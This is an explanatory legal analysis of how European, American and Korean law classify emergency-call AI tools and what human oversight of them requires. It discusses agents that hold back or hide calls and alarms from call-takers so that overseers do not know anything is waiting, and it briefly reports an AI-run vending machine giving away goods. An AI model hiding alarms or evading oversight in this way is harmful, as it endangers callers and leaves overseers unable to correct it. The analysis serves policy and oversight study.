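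## How the law separates assisting from deciding

A tool for a control room that answers 112, Europe's emergency number, could come in three versions. The first transcribes calls. The second also suggests a priority for each waiting call, but leaves the queue unchanged and lets a call-taker decide whom to answer first. The third orders the queue itself. The strict rule would separate the second version from the third, because only the third changes the order in which people see calls. European law instead distinguishes between transcribing a call and judging it, which separates the first version from the other two.

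### What makes a dispatch tool high-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act excludes systems built exclusively for military use, but it covers civilian emergency services in some detail. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. Point 5(d) of one list of these, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers AI intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", dispatch first responders, set priorities among dispatches or triage emergency patients.

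The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place transcription software outside point 5(d), even if it picks out keywords, because it doesn't evaluate the call. They classify software that examines waiting calls and alerts a call-taker to those that seem life-threatening as high-risk, although the call-taker still decides what to do. Software that assigns urgency and routes responders is also high-risk. The imagined tool therefore becomes high-risk in its second version and remains so when it starts to reorder the queue.

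Another high-risk example is an assistant that listens to a call, compares it with earlier calls and looks for signs of a life-threatening emergency. This closely resembles the Copenhagen system. Software whose warnings a dispatcher can ignore is therefore in the same legal class as software that sends the ambulance.

The European Commission reasons that a system's risk class depends on its purpose, which doesn't change when a person is added at the end of the process. A provider therefore can't take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". This is a sensible precaution because hurried people often accept a machine's advice or have no time to check it. But it also means that a provider doesn't get a lower risk class by building the second version instead of the third.

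A small difference in design can cross the boundary. Highlighting every mention of breathing in a transcript draws no conclusion about the call, but highlighting only the calls in which someone seems to have stopped breathing does. Non-emergency lines are harder to classify. The Commission looks to another EU law for the meaning of "emergency call", and that law describes contact made to request and receive emergency relief. Someone who rings a non-emergency number about noise next door isn't asking for that. A supplier of software like San Diego's could therefore argue that the software falls outside point 5(d), even though one of its tasks is to recognise emergencies.

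The draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, won't be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

Systems that handle other kinds of alarm are classed as high-risk under different rules, or not at all. Hospital software can be high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device. Annex III also covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An ordinary company's agent for closing security alerts would usually fit neither description.

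A control-room filter could fall outside what the Act treats as a safety function. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, describes a safety function as an intended purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property. This excludes software meant solely for user assistance or service efficiency. A supplier might describe an agent that hides nuisance alarms from grid operators as a way to reduce their workload. A regulator could answer that a filter able to hide a failing power line affects safety however the supplier describes it, but the supplier makes the first assessment.

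### Four ways out of the high-risk class

Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk class if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. Its provider has to show that it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data or finding duplicates. Scoring or ranking cases generally goes too far.
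- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by tidying the wording of an incident report. It may refine the result but not replace it.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review. A tool that searched last month's calls for inconsistent priorities might qualify.
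- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching records. A specific recommendation about the case is no longer preparation.

The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt, though regulators can check. The Commission reads the conditions for exemption narrowly, and a system that profiles people cannot be exempt. One of the Commission's emergency examples is a map that shows commanders the locations and body temperatures of casualties. The map is exempt as long as it only organises the facts, but it would lose the exemption if it ranked the casualties for treatment.

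The example most relevant to holding back alarms comes from immigration. Software may sort the papers in a visa file into folders and mark exact duplicates without becoming high-risk, provided it doesn't filter out or hide any documents. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page on public benefits and emergency services, makes a similar point about delay. It treats software that prioritises applications for unemployment support as high-risk, partly because the software influences when people get the support. On this view, hiding a document or delaying an application can shape a decision even if an official formally makes it.

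The same reasoning applies to merging reports during a surge in calls. Deleting a duplicate file is clerical work, but deciding that two callers are describing the same flooded road is a judgement about both calls. The second caller may be trapped in a car that the first didn't see.

The law treats routing less consistently. It classes software that routes emergency responders as high-risk, but not software that only recommends which official should assess a benefits application. This difference is reasonable if every official would reach the application in time, but less so if the software sends urgent cases to someone with a three-week backlog.

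A supplier can't avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among several agents. Suppose one agent transcribes calls, a second scores them and a third sorts the queue. The transcriber alone would fall outside point 5(d), but the European Commission would assess the three together because their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The draft explicitly mentions agentic systems.

The makers of a general-purpose agent may never have thought about emergency calls. According to the draft's general principles, the agent's intended purpose still includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them only in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. If the provider did exclude emergency work and a control room connected the agent to its 112 queue anyway, the control room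 could take on the provider's legal duties, because it would have changed the agent's intended purpose.

### What oversight has to include, and from when

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

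- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much (automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation;
- stop the system, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

These powers suit a tool that suggests priorities, since the call-taker sees the suggestion and can ignore it. They also work for a reordered queue if she can see all of it and has time to look. They work poorly when an agent has held a call back, because she doesn't know there is anything to override. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the Act's idea of automation bias as overtrust in AI outputs, which is hard to apply to a call-taker who assumes no call is waiting because her screen shows none.

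The duty to let people monitor for anomalies supports a better argument. A regulator could read it as requiring a record, and perhaps a live list, of the calls an agent has held back, though this would still allow the agent to hold them back.

Article 14 sets no minimum time for oversight either. A call-taker with 15 seconds can know that people rely on machines too much and still lack the time to check this one. The requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" could be read to include having enough time. Oversight must also be proportionate to a system's risks and autonomy, so regulators could demand more of it for the version that reorders calls than for the one that makes suggestions.

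If the stop button simply switched off the third version of the tool during a surge, callers might disappear from the control room's screen. A safe state would probably show every waiting call again, in order of arrival.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, the Act normally requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU lawmakers did not extend this requirement to emergency calls, where two checks could use up all the available time.

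None of these duties applies to dispatch tools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the core requirements haven't changed.

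Tools already in use before the duties start have longer to comply. According to the draft guidelines, the Act applies to older systems only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Since public authorities run many emergency control rooms, an unchanged dispatch tool could operate for almost four more years without meeting Article 14. In *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) expects that emergency services will have to review some of their practices.

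### American software for clinicians who have no time to check

In the United States, much depends on whether the software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that supports clinical decisions from that category if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, and it must support or advise a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

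The last condition is hard to meet in an emergency. In its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, the FDA treats software for time-critical decisions as a device because a clinician may not have time to review the basis of a recommendation before acting on it. The revision relaxed the policy elsewhere, including for some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

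Software that explains its recommendation doesn't necessarily let a doctor judge it for herself. If she has 60 seconds to act and needs 90 to check the software's reasons against the patient's record, she has to trust it, however clearly it presents them. The FDA therefore treats lack of time as a reason for more scrutiny before software reaches the clinic. By contrast, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons relaxes its approval requirement for some urgent defences.

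A product that counts as a device can still be sold, but its manufacturer usually needs FDA clearance or approval, with evidence suited to the risk. Many hospital alarms would be devices even if the decisions they support weren't urgent, because they analyse signals from the patient.

The imagined dispatch tool would probably not be a device if it only transcribed calls. It probably would be if it suggested priorities for medical calls, since those suggestions are urgent and concern a patient's condition. Many American call-takers also aren't health professionals, so the exclusion might not apply to software that advises them. Reordering medical calls would probably make the tool a device too. None of this applies to a tool used only for fires and burglaries, although a wrong priority could be just as deadly there.

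### South Korea, and the three versions compared

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights and are used in areas the Act lists, including healthcare, energy, drinking water, transport and certain decisions by public bodies. Operators of these systems must manage risks, explain results where technically feasible, protect users, keep records and have people supervise them.

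The Act doesn't list emergency calls by name. A 119 tool, such as Seoul's callbot, might still count as high-impact because it affects medical care or because a public body uses it to make decisions about citizens. Reordering calls is the function most likely to qualify, and transcribing them is the least likely.

| | Transcribes calls | Suggests a priority | Reorders the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
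| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| US medical-device law | Probably not a device | Probably a device, for medical calls | Probably a device, for medical calls |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Probably not high-impact | Possibly high-impact | More likely high-impact |
| Strict rule | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

The American and Korean entries are inferences from the general wording of those laws, while the European entries follow examples the Commission has published.

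### Whether any of these laws forbids holding back an alarm

None of the three laws has a general ban on letting an agent hold back an alarm. The EU prohibits some uses of AI, including social scoring and manipulative techniques, but not filtering emergency calls. The Commission stresses that high-risk systems are legal if they meet the requirements. An agent that ended 112 calls by itself would therefore be in the same class as one that only suggested priorities, though its provider would have more risk to control.

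The FDA's category for scan-triage software comes closest to a ban, because it excludes products that remove cases from the reading queue. But that limit only defines the category, so a manufacturer could still ask the FDA to authorise such software by another route.

Other laws may be stricter. The Commission warns that appearing among its examples doesn't make a system lawful, and an emergency service that let software turn callers away could be breaching its own duty to respond. A family might also sue for negligence after a missed case. Such claims would depend on national law and usually come after the harm, so they pressure a service to test its agent but don't establish in advance how many missed cases are too many.

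The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but it doesn't set an acceptable rate of missed emergencies either. One provider could review 300 held-back calls and another 30,000, and both could claim to comply, even though the second would have far stronger evidence. A technical standard could require a particular level of evidence.

### Doubts about oversight of fast agents

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that the Act's oversight provisions appear ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. They argue that EU lawmakers assumed an AI system would have clear boundaries when it went into use, stable risks afterwards, and providers and users with distinct responsibilities. An agent that plans, uses tools and adapts to its surroundings fits none of these assumptions well.

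Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its offices, where it lost money. Months later, an improved version with better oversight did much better there, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The stakes were trivial, but the example shows why a test before deployment may reveal little about how an agent will behave in a new place. A dispatch agent that had learned how people in one city describe emergencies could have the same problem in another.

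Gardhouse and colleagues are mainly concerned with how independently agents act, and speed makes their objection stronger. Suppose 240 callers are waiting, another joins every 15 seconds, and the agent re-sorts the queue each time. A supervisor can't review 240 positions before the next order replaces them, so she has little practical power to override any particular result.

But Article 14 requires effective oversight during use, not her approval of every result. That oversight could mean watching for signs of trouble, checking a sample of calls and stopping the agent when something is wrong. People could also limit the agent beforehand, for example by forbidding it to leave any caller waiting more than 15 minutes. The Act is flexible enough to accept such arrangements, so oversight of a fast agent may still be possible despite the scholars' objection.

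Article 14 is flexible, so providers and control rooms have to guess what will count as effective oversight. Because it sets no sample size, checking 1 call in 100 might satisfy one regulator and not another. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Those could settle whether, when the agent holds back a call, a call-taker must be able to see it in time to answer it.
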